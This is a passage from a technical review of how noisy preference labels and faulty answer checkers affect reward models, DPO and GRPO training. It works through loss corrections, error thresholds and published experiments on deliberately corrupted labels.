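Suppose the model scores the better answer 2 points higher than the worse one. The usual loss is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it is wrong. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. Since 80% of labels are right, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the usual loss with a clean label. The correction cancels the effect of the flipped labels on average, without anyone having to identify them.

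But the correction adds no information. The two possible losses were 2 apart before it and are 3.3 apart after it, which multiplies their variance by 2.8, the noise factor for 20% flips. The correction removes the bias but adds random variation, so the developer still needs the extra labels to average it out. The corrected loss also has no lower limit, so a network that memorises single labels can keep lowering it by widening its score gaps.

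*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied the correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. An answer's reward is how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was. Ordinary DPO almost stops pushing once the policy strongly favours the recorded winner, but it still pushes hard when a label contradicts the policy. Flipped labels therefore pull a correct reward gap between the two answers back towards zero. With the correction at η = 20%, labels that agree with a confident policy keep a weight of 0.33, and labels that contradict it get 1.33. The two pushes balance because the labels that agree are four times as common.

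Chowdhury and colleagues compare this correction with an earlier method, conservative DPO, which adds a share η of the opposite loss instead of subtracting it. This has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time. With η at 20%, the multiplication rule gives a combined flip rate of 32%, and the fitted gap in the example falls from about 1 to about 0.6. Conservative DPO may still help by discouraging overconfidence, but it moves the gap away from its true value.

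For the corrected version, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall in true reward, compared with the best possible policy, is at most of order

(1/(1−2η)) · √(d/n)

where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of adjustable parameters. To keep this bound constant as η rises, n must grow by the noise factor. The proof applies to policies of a simple (log-linear) form and requires that the starting model's answers cover the relevant possibilities well. It also treats the flip rate as known, though in practice the researchers tune it by trying several values on held-out data.

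Overestimating the flip rate η does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the true flip rate is 20% and the true gap is again 2, so that 73% of recorded labels favour the better answer. A developer who assumes 10% gets a fitted gap of 1.3, which is closer to the truth than with no correction. For a developer who assumes 30%, matching the recorded labels would require clean raters to choose the better answer 107% of the time. No gap is large enough for that, so training widens it indefinitely. Since estimates of the error rate in HH-RLHF differ so widely, it seems safer to assume too little noise than too much.

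Angluin and Laird estimate the noise rate η from the noisy data alone. Every rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of at least η, and the correct rule disagrees at exactly η, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates estimates η. They first guess that η is below 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, drawing fresh examples each time, and stop when the best rule's disagreement rate is clearly below the guessed bound. This works only if the correct rule is among the candidates. If it isn't, the estimate includes the model's own errors and comes out too high, which is the dangerous direction for loss correction.

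Researchers have since extended the correction to the rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Recent guarantees for preference learning

Im and Li reach a similar conclusion without any correction, for DPO and several related methods. They assume that training stops early and that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example form two tight, well-separated clusters. Under those conditions the trained model orders nearly all new pairs correctly at any flip rate up to

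1/2 − (a constant) · √(log N / N)

where N is the number of comparisons and the constant grows as the clusters spread out. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 comparisons cuts the distance from 50% almost in half. Turned around, the requirement says that N must grow roughly as 1/(1−2η)², apart from the logarithm.

The clarity of the comparisons matters as well as their number. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the reward a developer loses by picking the answer with the highest estimated score instead of the truly best one. Without any assumption about clarity, the bound grows with the cube root of the squared error in the estimated scores, so halving the bound requires an eightfold reduction in squared error. If the best answer always wins by a clear margin, the bound is proportional to the squared error, so halving the error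 halves the bound. Random flips pull every winning probability towards 50% by the same proportion, so they worsen the constants in the bound but don't change the exponent.

Losing many labels need not reduce reward by much. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution. They show that the most a policy can gain from M comparisons grows only as √(log M), provided the developer lets the policy move far enough from its starting point to use them. This upper limit is the same whether raters always choose the better answer or choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and noise reduces the gain they prove is attainable only by a constant factor. Their method compares every pair in a fixed set of answers once and scores each answer by its share of wins.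 With 300,000 comparisons, the set holds 774 answers, each judged 773 times, so errors average out even though nobody judges the same pair twice.

A noise factor of 4 has the same effect as cutting the data from 300,000 comparisons to 75,000. By the same formula, that cut lowers the ceiling by about 5% if every answer is relevant to every prompt, which is encouraging for a developer with plenty of data. But the proof assumes Bradley–Terry noise, so it doesn't cover careless mistakes on clear pairs. Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels test the factor more directly.

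### More than two possible labels

The threshold of 50% belongs to labels with two values. With more values, the true label only has to be more common than each of the wrong ones. Suppose there are k possible labels and errors spread evenly over the k−1 wrong ones. The true label then appears with probability 1−η and each wrong label with probability η/(k−1), so the true label stays in front as long as

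η < (k−1)/k

This gives 50% for two labels, 80% for five, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

A high error rate can therefore do little harm. If raters choose among ten labels and are wrong 60% of the time, the true label gets 40% of the choices and each wrong label gets 6.7%. After about 13 choices, the true label leads any given wrong label by two standard errors. With two labels and raters who are wrong only 30% of the time, the same lead takes 21 choices.

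The correct label can win with less than half the votes only if the errors are spread over several wrong labels. If all the errors land on one wrong label, the correct label needs more than half the votes, however many other labels were available. Graded ratings are probably closer to this case than to an even spread, because a rater who misjudges an answer that deserves a 4 is much more likely to give it a 5 than a 1. If raters give the correct 4 40% of the time and a 5 45% of the time, adding more raters makes it more certain that 5 will win the vote.

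## What happens to reward models when labels are corrupted on purpose

Experimenters who flip labels on purpose know how much noise they added, so they can test whether trained networks follow the noise factor. The best-known early test used images, several years before developers routinely trained language models on human feedback.

### Images with mostly random labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) worked mainly with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. They kept every correctly labeled image and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for each clean one, a small convolutional network (a design suited to images) still recognised 91% of new digits. Networks tolerated less noise on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, a larger network reached 85% with 10 random labels per clean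 one.

The MNIST result makes sense because a random label is right one time in ten, and the correct label only has to be slightly more common than each of the other nine. Out of 101 labels, about 11 are correct and about 10 go to each wrong digit.

Much of the averaging happens during training. Within each batch of examples, the updates from random labels roughly cancel while those from clean labels add up. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made a network more tolerant of noise. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by training on the average loss that the random labels would produce. Accuracy then didn't fall at all as the noise rose, so the random labels did harm because each batch averaged over too few of them, not because they biased the network towards a wrong answer.

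The network failed to learn the task below some critical number of clean labels, and well above that number, more data added little. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when random labels outnumbered them 10 to 1, and about 10,000 when the ratio was 50 to 1. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 to about 510,000, a 23-fold increase.

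The noise factor predicts nearly the same increase. Clean labels make up 1/11 of the first dataset and 1/51 of the second, so the signal is 4.6 times weaker in the second, and the predicted increase is the square of that, or 21.5 times. The close match is partly luck, since both thresholds are round numbers from a graph. With ten classes, the random variation in the labels also changes slightly, and allowing for that lowers the prediction to about 17.5. Still, the number of labels needed clearly grew with the square of the dilution. If it had grown only in proportion, the second dataset would have needed about 100,000 labels.

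Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the random labels towards particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the favoured wrong digit was almost as common as the right one. They stopped where the two were equally common, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where a wrong digit is more common than the right one.

### Adding wrong labels or replacing right ones

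Rolnick and colleagues added noisy labels to a fixed set of clean ones, whereas earlier experimenters had mostly replaced clean labels with wrong ones. Replacement both adds wrong labels and removes right ones, and Rolnick and colleagues found that losing the right labels does more harm.

Two experiments with 25% label noise can differ by a factor of two in how much information their labels give the learner. For example, two experimenters might each start with 10,000 clean comparisons. The first adds another 10,000 labeled by coin toss, while the second replaces 5,000 of the original labels with coin tosses. In both datasets, 25% of the labels are wrong, so the noise factor is 4. But the first dataset has 20,000 labels, equivalent to 5,000 clean ones, and the second has 10,000, equivalent to 2,500.

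Experiments on reward models usually replace correct labels with wrong ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard protocol, in which the experimenter randomly picks a fixed share of the pairs in an existing dataset and swaps the preferred and rejected answers. This is convenient because public preference datasets have a fixed size and a swap requires no new answers or raters. But any fall in accuracy combines the effect of adding wrong labels with the effect of having fewer right ones.

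An experimenter could separate the effect of losing correct labels from the effect of adding wrong ones by training another model with the pairs selected for corruption deleted instead of swapped. Deleting 30% of the pairs leaves 70% of the data, while swapping them leaves data worth only 16% of the original by the noise factor. Most of the damage at that rate should therefore come from the wrong labels.

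Replacing correct labels with wrong ones is the right test for a developer who can collect a fixed number of comparisons and wants to know how much careless rating harms the reward model. It is less useful to a developer who has a clean dataset and is deciding whether to add some doubtful labels.

### Accuracy barely moves at first

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels are flipped.

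When 30% of the labels were flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and most kept more than 90%. These percentages make the noisy models look better than they are, because guessing already gets half of all comparisons right. If the best accuracy is 70%, a model that keeps 90% of it scores 63% and has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. A model that keeps 79% scores 55% and has lost about three quarters of that advantage.

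Two experiments from 2026 can be compared on this stricter scale. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50% of the pairs swapped. The smaller of the two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters), lost 0.9, 2.5, 4.5 and 17.4 points of accuracy at the four nonzero swap rates. At 50% the labels carry no information, so 17.4 points is the model's entire advantage over guessing. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar test of DPO on the same dataset, using Pythia (2.8 billion parameters). The rewards implied by the trained policy ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly when no flips were added to the training data, and 57.0% when 40% of the training pairs were flipped.

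| Flip rate added | Signal left in the labels | Advantage over guessing that Wu's smaller model kept | Advantage that DPO kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| 20% | 60% | 86% | 97% |
| 30% | 40% | 74% | 64% |
| 40% | 20% | not tested | 53% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The second column is 1−2η. The DPO policy did slightly better at 20% than at 10%, but in both experiments accuracy fell much more slowly than the signal did. A larger reward model behaved the same way in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. With half of its graded training labels replaced by random ones, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, compared with 84.3% without added noise. Replacing half the grades at random halves the signal, as a flip rate of 25% would, but the model kept three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

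Accuracy is stable partly because it rises slowly as data is added. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, from a dataset of summaries, that doubling the number of comparisons adds 1.1 points of accuracy. A flip rate of 30% has a noise factor of 6.25, equivalent to halving the dataset 2.6 times, so it should lower accuracy by only about 2.9 points. The same calculation gives losses of 0.7 and 1.6 points for flip rates of 10% and 20%.

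Wu's losses of 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points are all somewhat larger than this, though the estimate comes from a different dataset and is only a rough guide. Shen and colleagues' own results also show larger losses than expected. On HH-RLHF, their reward models needed only 10 to 25% of the data to reach 95% of full accuracy. Flipping 30% of the labels should be like keeping 16% of the data, so the models should have lost around 5% of their accuracy. They lost between 7 and 21%, depending on the model.

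So the noise factor roughly predicts the scale of the damage to a trained network but seems to understate it. Training settings may explain part of the gap. Rolnick and colleagues found that noisier labels call for a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training), whereas Wu kept each model's learning rate the same at every noise level.

### What accuracy hides

Accuracy also understates the damage because it measures only which answer scores higher. As earlier sections showed, random flips shrink the gap between two scores without changing which is larger. Suppose a reward model estimates each gap with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.3. If the true gap is 2, the model almost never misranks the pair. Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the gap to 0.63, but the model still misranks only about 2% of such pairs. If the true gap is 0.5, the same flips shrink it to 0.2 and raise the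 error rate from 5% to 26%. Accuracy therefore falls first on close pairs, and a test set with many clear pairs will show little of the drop.

Wu measured the shrinkage directly, using the margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in the test set. The margin halved at a swap rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Both rates come from a smooth curve fitted through the five rates tested, and Wu did not train a model at either one. HH-RLHF already contains errors, so the total flip rates were higher. If the original error rate is 24.5%, swaps of 16% and 33% bring the total to about 33% and 41%.

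If a reward model fitted its labels perfectly, swapping 25% of them would halve very small reward gaps. Larger gaps would halve at lower swap rates, about 20% for a true gap of 2. This is compatible with DeBERTa's margin halving at 16%, but not with Gemma's halving at 33%. Gemma may not have fitted even the original labels closely, since Wu trained for only one pass over the data. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but these two also differ in design and learning rate, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

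Noisy labels made the models unsure more than they made them wrong. As the swap rate rose from 0 to 50%, the share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero, but the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence didn't grow. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in their reward models, whose predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% as noise increased. On UltraFeedback, this improved calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual results), and the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean a better model, because a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% is also well calibrated.

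A smaller margin can slow the policy's training if the developer doesn't rescale the rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a policy learns slowly when its likely answers all receive similar rewards, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. In their proof, the minimum training time scales inversely with the cube root of the reward variance. Halving every score cuts the variance to a quarter and so raises that minimum by a factor of about 1.6. But Razin and colleagues also point out that developers commonly rescale rewards to a standard spread, and GRPO does so for every group of rollouts. If label noise only shrank all the scores in proportion, rescaling would undo it.

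Rescaling can't undo the rest of the damage. The reward model's estimation errors don't shrink along with the gaps, so stretching the scores back to their old spread enlarges the errors too. In the example above, the error of 0.3 was small compared with a gap of 2 but is about half the size of a gap of 0.63.

Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many rankings change. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed its ranking on 11% of the test pairs, although its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would probably happen whenever someone retrained the model. Comparing two models pair by pair with a statistical test is more sensitive than comparing their accuracies. In Wu's experiment, such a test detected swaps of 20% in every comparison and swaps of 10% in 64% of them. However,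 the test needs a reference model trained on labels known to be clean, which a developer with noisy data doesn't have.

### Choosing the best of many answers

A reward model matters because of how it affects a policy's answers. Best-of-N sampling can be used to study this effect without the compute needed to train a policy. The experimenter samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Wu did this for 200 prompts with up to 64 answers each, using the reward models trained on swapped labels as the proxy reward to choose answers, and the model trained on the original labels as the gold reward to evaluate those choices.

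With no swaps, choosing answers by the proxy raised the gold score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as the swap rate rose, and at 50% the chosen answers were essentially no better than random ones. But the proxy scores kept rising with N for every reward model, including the one trained at 50%.

The highest proxy score among N samples tends to rise with N, even if the proxy measures nothing. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The gold score rises by 2.3 of its own standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between the two rewards, so it doesn't rise at all if the correlation is zero. A developer who watches only the proxy score therefore can't tell a good reward model from a useless one.

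The model trained with 50% of its labels corrupted tended to give longer answers higher scores. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels. When labels carry no information about quality, a model's scores can still depend on some incidental property of the text.

Labels carry no information at a 50% swap rate, so any theory would predict the zero gain there. The steady decline at lower swap rates is the more useful result. The gold reward comes from a model trained on HH-RLHF, so the experiment can't show the harm done by errors already in the dataset.

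Aouad and colleagues ran a larger best-of-N experiment that varied the amount of data as well as the noise. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the rater and supplied the gold reward. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons and sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. With error-free labels, this peak grew almost exactly as their theory predicts, following √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For a reward model with 600 million parameters, the formula explained 99% of the variation in the peaks.

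Aouad and colleagues then redrew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of the 300,000 labels wrong. The formula still explained 95% of the variation, and 96% for a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their theory predicts that noisy labels will follow the trend only once there are enough comparisons for the errors to average out. They suggest that this explains the slightly looser fit, but they did not test this separately.

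The fit describes the curve's shape, not its height. The formula leaves both the starting level and the slope free, so the fit would be just as good if noise lowered the reward at every dataset size. The errors were also of a milder kind, because they fell mostly on close comparisons. Flipping a third of the labels regardless of how close the comparison was would be a harder test.

Best-of-N results don't show what happens when a policy keeps training against a noisy reward model. An early experiment, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), tested this using small reward models with 25% or 35% of labels corrupted. Combining the scores of several separately trained reward models improved the results of both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. At 25% noise, a policy trained against the combined scores stayed near its best performance through a 10,000-step run.

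### Why the effect on policies looks harsher

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) report in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that raising the noise rate by 10 points can lower a policy's performance by 30 points. This seems incompatible with the finding that flipping 30% of the labels hardly affects reward models.

The researchers used a language model with 770 million parameters, small for its time, to generate pairs of summaries and chatbot replies. An 11-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold reward, labeled the pairs. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels, then trained the language model on the comparisons with DPO. They measured performance by win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold reward scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

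The 30-point loss occurs only at the highest noise rates. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The noise factor also rises slowly at first, then grows without limit as the noise rate approaches 50%. Accuracy falls steeply at high noise rates too. Wu's smaller model lost 17.4 points in total, 12.9 of them between 30% and 50% noise. The two kinds of experiment therefore agree more closely than their headline results do.

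The win rate also has more room to fall. Gao and colleagues treat the gold reward as always right, so a perfect policy could win every comparison. Wu and Shen and colleagues tested their reward models on the datasets' own labels, which contain errors. As shown earlier, these errors make any loss of skill look smaller, by about half if 24.5% of the test labels are wrong.

At a noise rate of 45%, the trained policies still beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels were random, they won less than half the time, so training had left them slightly worse than the starting model.

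Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help in general, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, made the results worse. Discarding close pairs helped when most errors fell on such pairs. Keeping only pairs in which the better answer had at least an 80% chance of winning under Bradley–Terry removed over half of the data but improved performance at every noise rate. The filter didn't help with uniform flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It also used the gold reward to decide which pairs were close, so a developer would need another way to estimate the gaps.

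Gao and colleagues tried three types of noise, which did about equal damage at equal rates. They conclude that the damage depends on the rate of noise rather than the type, but all three types were random errors that left the better answer more likely to win. *Learning Where It Matters* also tested flips that depended on answer length. With DPO, a 10% rate of these flips cut accuracy from 63.3% to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. Wu likewise found that swapping the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than swapping 30% at random.

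## When noisy rewards slow learning and when they reverse it

The reward models in the last section learned from fixed sets of comparisons. In RLVR, each round of rollouts adds new errors and starts from a policy that earlier errors have already changed. Under simple assumptions, the damage still doesn't build up. Random errors make each update smaller but don't change its average direction, as long as the checker is better than chance.

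### Why random errors only shrink the update

Suppose a checker's errors depend only on whether an output is right. Write FP for the false positive rate, FN for the false negative rate, and r for the true reward, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong output earns a reward with probability FP and a right one with probability 1 − FN. Since J = 1 − FP − FN, a single line covers both cases:

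average recorded reward = FP + J·r

A policy-gradient method, of which GRPO is one, samples outputs and multiplies the reward of each by the change to the model that would make that output more likely. The average of these products is the policy gradient, the direction in which average reward rises fastest. With the formula above in place of the reward, the gradient splits into two parts. The constant FP pushes up every output the policy writes, right or wrong. But the policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so it can't make everything more likely at once, and these pushes average to zero. The other part is J times what a perfect checker would give:

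expected gradient with noisy rewards = J × expected gradient with true rewards

GRPO removes the constant more directly, by subtracting the group's mean reward. If every rollout's expected reward rises by 0.1, the expected mean also rises by 0.1, so the subtraction cancels the increase.

J therefore plays the same role here as 1−2η did for comparisons, and the two are equal when both kinds of error have the same rate η. The noise threshold is J = 0, where the two error rates sum to 100%.

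### The equation for the share of wrong outputs

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad and colleagues worked out the consequences for a single question that the policy answers wrongly with probability p. The average recorded reward is then q = 1 − FN − J·p, with standard deviation σ(p) = √(q(1−q)). In a large group, the average advantage of a right rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by

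gap = J / σ(p)

If the policy chooses between one right and one wrong answer and each update is small, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −α · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1−p)²

where α is the learning rate and t counts updates. One factor of p(1−p) reflects the need for both right and wrong rollouts, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. The other arises because a probability near 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in the model.

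Everything in the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is above 0, the share of wrong outputs falls towards zero. If J is 0, the average change is zero and the policy only drifts at random. If J is below 0, further training raises the share of wrong outputs towards 100%.

If the policy is never right, however, p = 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so nothing changes even with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training strengthens solutions the policy already finds occasionally but can't create ones it never finds. In practice, the policy has to find them fairly often, because if it solves a question once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group of eight rollouts in 1,250 will contain a solution.

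Most questions have several kinds of right and wrong solution. Rad and colleagues' fuller model accounts for this by multiplying the speed by a factor that depends on how evenly the policy spreads its attempts. The factor is positive, so the sign of J still decides the direction. When J is positive, the kind of right solution that was most common at the start also crowds out the other right ones.

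### Five times slower, or 25 times the rollouts

Suppose a checker flips 40% of its marks in both directions and the policy solves half of its attempts. Then J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Half of the recorded rewards are 1 with or without the flips, so σ stays at 0.5. The gap between right and wrong rollouts falls from 2 to 0.4, so learning is five times slower per update.

With 40% of rewards flipped, restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes 25 times as many rollouts, which is the noise factor for that flip rate. Each rollout also pushes the policy in directions unrelated to correctness, such as towards the rollout's particular wording, and these pushes cancel only over many rollouts. Their size depends on the spread of the rewards, which the flips haven't changed, so the random part of the update is as large as before while the useful part is a fifth as large. Averaging over n rollouts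 shrinks the random part by a factor of √n, so shrinking it to a fifth as well takes 25 times as many rollouts.

The two numbers are compatible. A developer could run five times as many updates with five times as many rollouts in each, which takes 25 times as many rollouts in total. Running five times as many updates of the original size would produce the same expected progress but about 2.2 times as much random drift.

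The slowdown equals 1/J only because the policy in this example is right half the time. At other success rates, the errors also change σ. The table shows the gap in advantage between right and wrong rollouts, calculated from Rad and colleagues' formula.

| Share of rollouts that are right | No errors | 20% false negatives only | 20% false positives only | 40% flips both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
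| 1% | 10.1 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 0.41 |

For very easy and very hard questions, flipping 40% of the reward labels slows learning about 25-fold. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps therefore understates the slowdown for these questions.

The bottom row shows why noisy training is slow to finish. When 99% of rollouts are right and the checker is perfect, a wrong rollout is a lone 0 among 1s, and GRPO penalises it heavily. If the checker also gives 0 to a fifth of the right rollouts, GRPO penalises the wrong one less. Rad and colleagues show that without these false negatives, the remaining share of errors eventually shrinks as 1/t², where t is training time. With any fixed rate of false negatives, it shrinks only as 1/t, so cutting errors to a tenth takes ten times as much training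 instead of about three times.

### False positives when right answers are rare

On hard questions, false positives do more damage than false negatives. Suppose the policy is right in 1% of rollouts, and the checker accepts every right rollout and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it rewards 10 right ones and 198 wrong ones, so fewer than 5% of the rewarded rollouts are right. A second checker with the same J of 0.8 accepts no wrong rollouts but rejects 20% of right ones, so it rewards 8 rollouts, all of them right.

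The number of rollouts needed for a given signal-to-noise ratio grows by

(σ with errors / (J × σ without errors))²

assuming, as before, that most of the random push has nothing to do with correctness. This factor is 1.25 for the false negatives and 26 for the false positives. On a question this hard, a 20% false positive rate therefore costs about as much as 40% flips do on a question that the policy solves half the time.

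On this question, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no right answer. With a perfect checker, these groups produce no update. With a 20% false positive rate, the checker rewards at least one wrong answer in 83% of these groups, and GRPO reinforces it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors in RLVR, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. These updates cancel out over time only if the accepted wrong answers have nothing in common.

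### The test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems with unit tests and randomly flipped the test verdicts at chosen error rates. They ran GRPO for 1,410 updates with eight rollouts per problem and repeated each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

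| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of J correctly predicted every time whether training would improve the model or make it worse. Training with a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs still clearly improved the model, while training with one only slightly worse than chance wiped out nearly all of the model's ability.

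That collapse was much faster than the theory predicts. At the starting accuracy, the gap in advantage is about 3.0 with true rewards and −0.2 with a J of −0.1, so the damage should have come roughly fifteen times more slowly than the clean improvement, but it was larger. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because a deteriorating policy writes longer answers. Their software gives no reward to answers over the length limit, so longer answers would add false negatives and lower J further.

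The two settings with a J of 0.3 confirm that false positives are worse when the policy is usually wrong. Rad and colleagues link the difference to their result on late convergence, but that result predicts that training finishes faster without false negatives, and the model trained without them did worse. The gap formula fits better, giving about 1.6 with false negatives only and 0.7 with false positives only at an accuracy of 12.8%. With real groups of eight, the values are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, because at a false negative rate of 70% nearly three quarters of groups contain no reward and the policy learns nothing from them.

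After 1,410 updates, the noisy runs were still behind the clean ones, so the experiment doesn't establish that both reach the same final performance. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about where longer runs would finish.

### When a penalty changes the endpoint

Rad and colleagues left out the penalty that developers often add to keep a policy close to its starting model. With the penalty, noise affects where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. This is because noise weakens the push from the rewards but not the penalty's pull towards the starting model, and training settles where the two balance.

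El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derived the endpoint for GRPO. If s₀ is the share of right outputs at the start and s the share at the end, then

log(s/(1−s)) = log(s₀/(1−s₀)) + J/(β·σ)

where β is the strength of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards at the endpoint. Suppose the policy starts at 30% and β is 2. With true rewards it ends at 54%, but with 40% flips only at 34%. No amount of further training closes this gap.

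With a weak penalty the difference disappears. At the β of 0.001 that Cai and colleagues use, the formula puts both endpoints so close to 100% that other limits on the policy would matter first. When J is below 0, Rad and colleagues show that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing completely, but the policy still ends up worse than it started.

### Correcting the rewards

Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both adapt the 2013 loss correction of Natarajan and colleagues to rewards. Their shared formula, which Cai and colleagues call the backward correction, inverts the equation for the average recorded reward:

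corrected reward = (recorded reward − FP) / J

With an FP of 10% and an FN of 30%, J is 0.6, so an accepted output gets a reward of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.6 = −0.17. Right outputs then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 and wrong ones average 0, which match the true rewards. The formula works only if J is positive and both error rates are known and the same for every output of a given kind.

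Ordinary GRPO undoes this correction. Subtracting the group mean removes the FP term, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J. El Mansouri and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives. Qwen3-0.6B scored 75.7% when trained without the correction, 75.4% with it, and 78.4% when trained on true rewards. The update should be the same in both noisy runs, so the 0.3-point difference shows roughly how much such scores vary by chance.

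Both groups therefore changed the division as well. Cai and colleagues divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. El Mansouri and colleagues either skip the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, or divide by Z, an estimate of the variance of the true rewards. To get Z, they subtract the variance that the noise adds from the variance of the corrected rewards. Dividing by Z raised the score to 77.9%, most of the way to the clean result, in a test of one model at one noise level. But the derivation requires dividing by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. On a question that the policy solves half the time, dividing by 0.25 instead of 0.5 makes the update twice as large as intended.

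If advantages are not divided by the group's spread, the backward correction does change them, but when the error rates are the same for all questions, it only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. A developer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate or, with an optimiser that sets its own step size, by weakening the penalty. This rescaling can help because it restores the balance between reward and penalty, but it doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio.

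With Dr. GRPO and artificial noise on GSM8K, El Mansouri and colleagues report gains at all five noise levels they tried, for both models.

| Model | False positives, false negatives | Without correction | With correction | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30%, 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 74.3% |
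| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 35.0% | 38.5% | 65.7% |

At 10% and 20%, the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on true rewards by more than five points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which discourages overfitting. Another possibility is that the clean run would also have benefited from larger steps. An uncorrected run with its learning rate multiplied by 1/J would help distinguish these explanations.

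They also replaced the artificial noise with existing reward models, counting positive scores as 1 and the rest as 0. On mathematics, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the correction added 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for the other.

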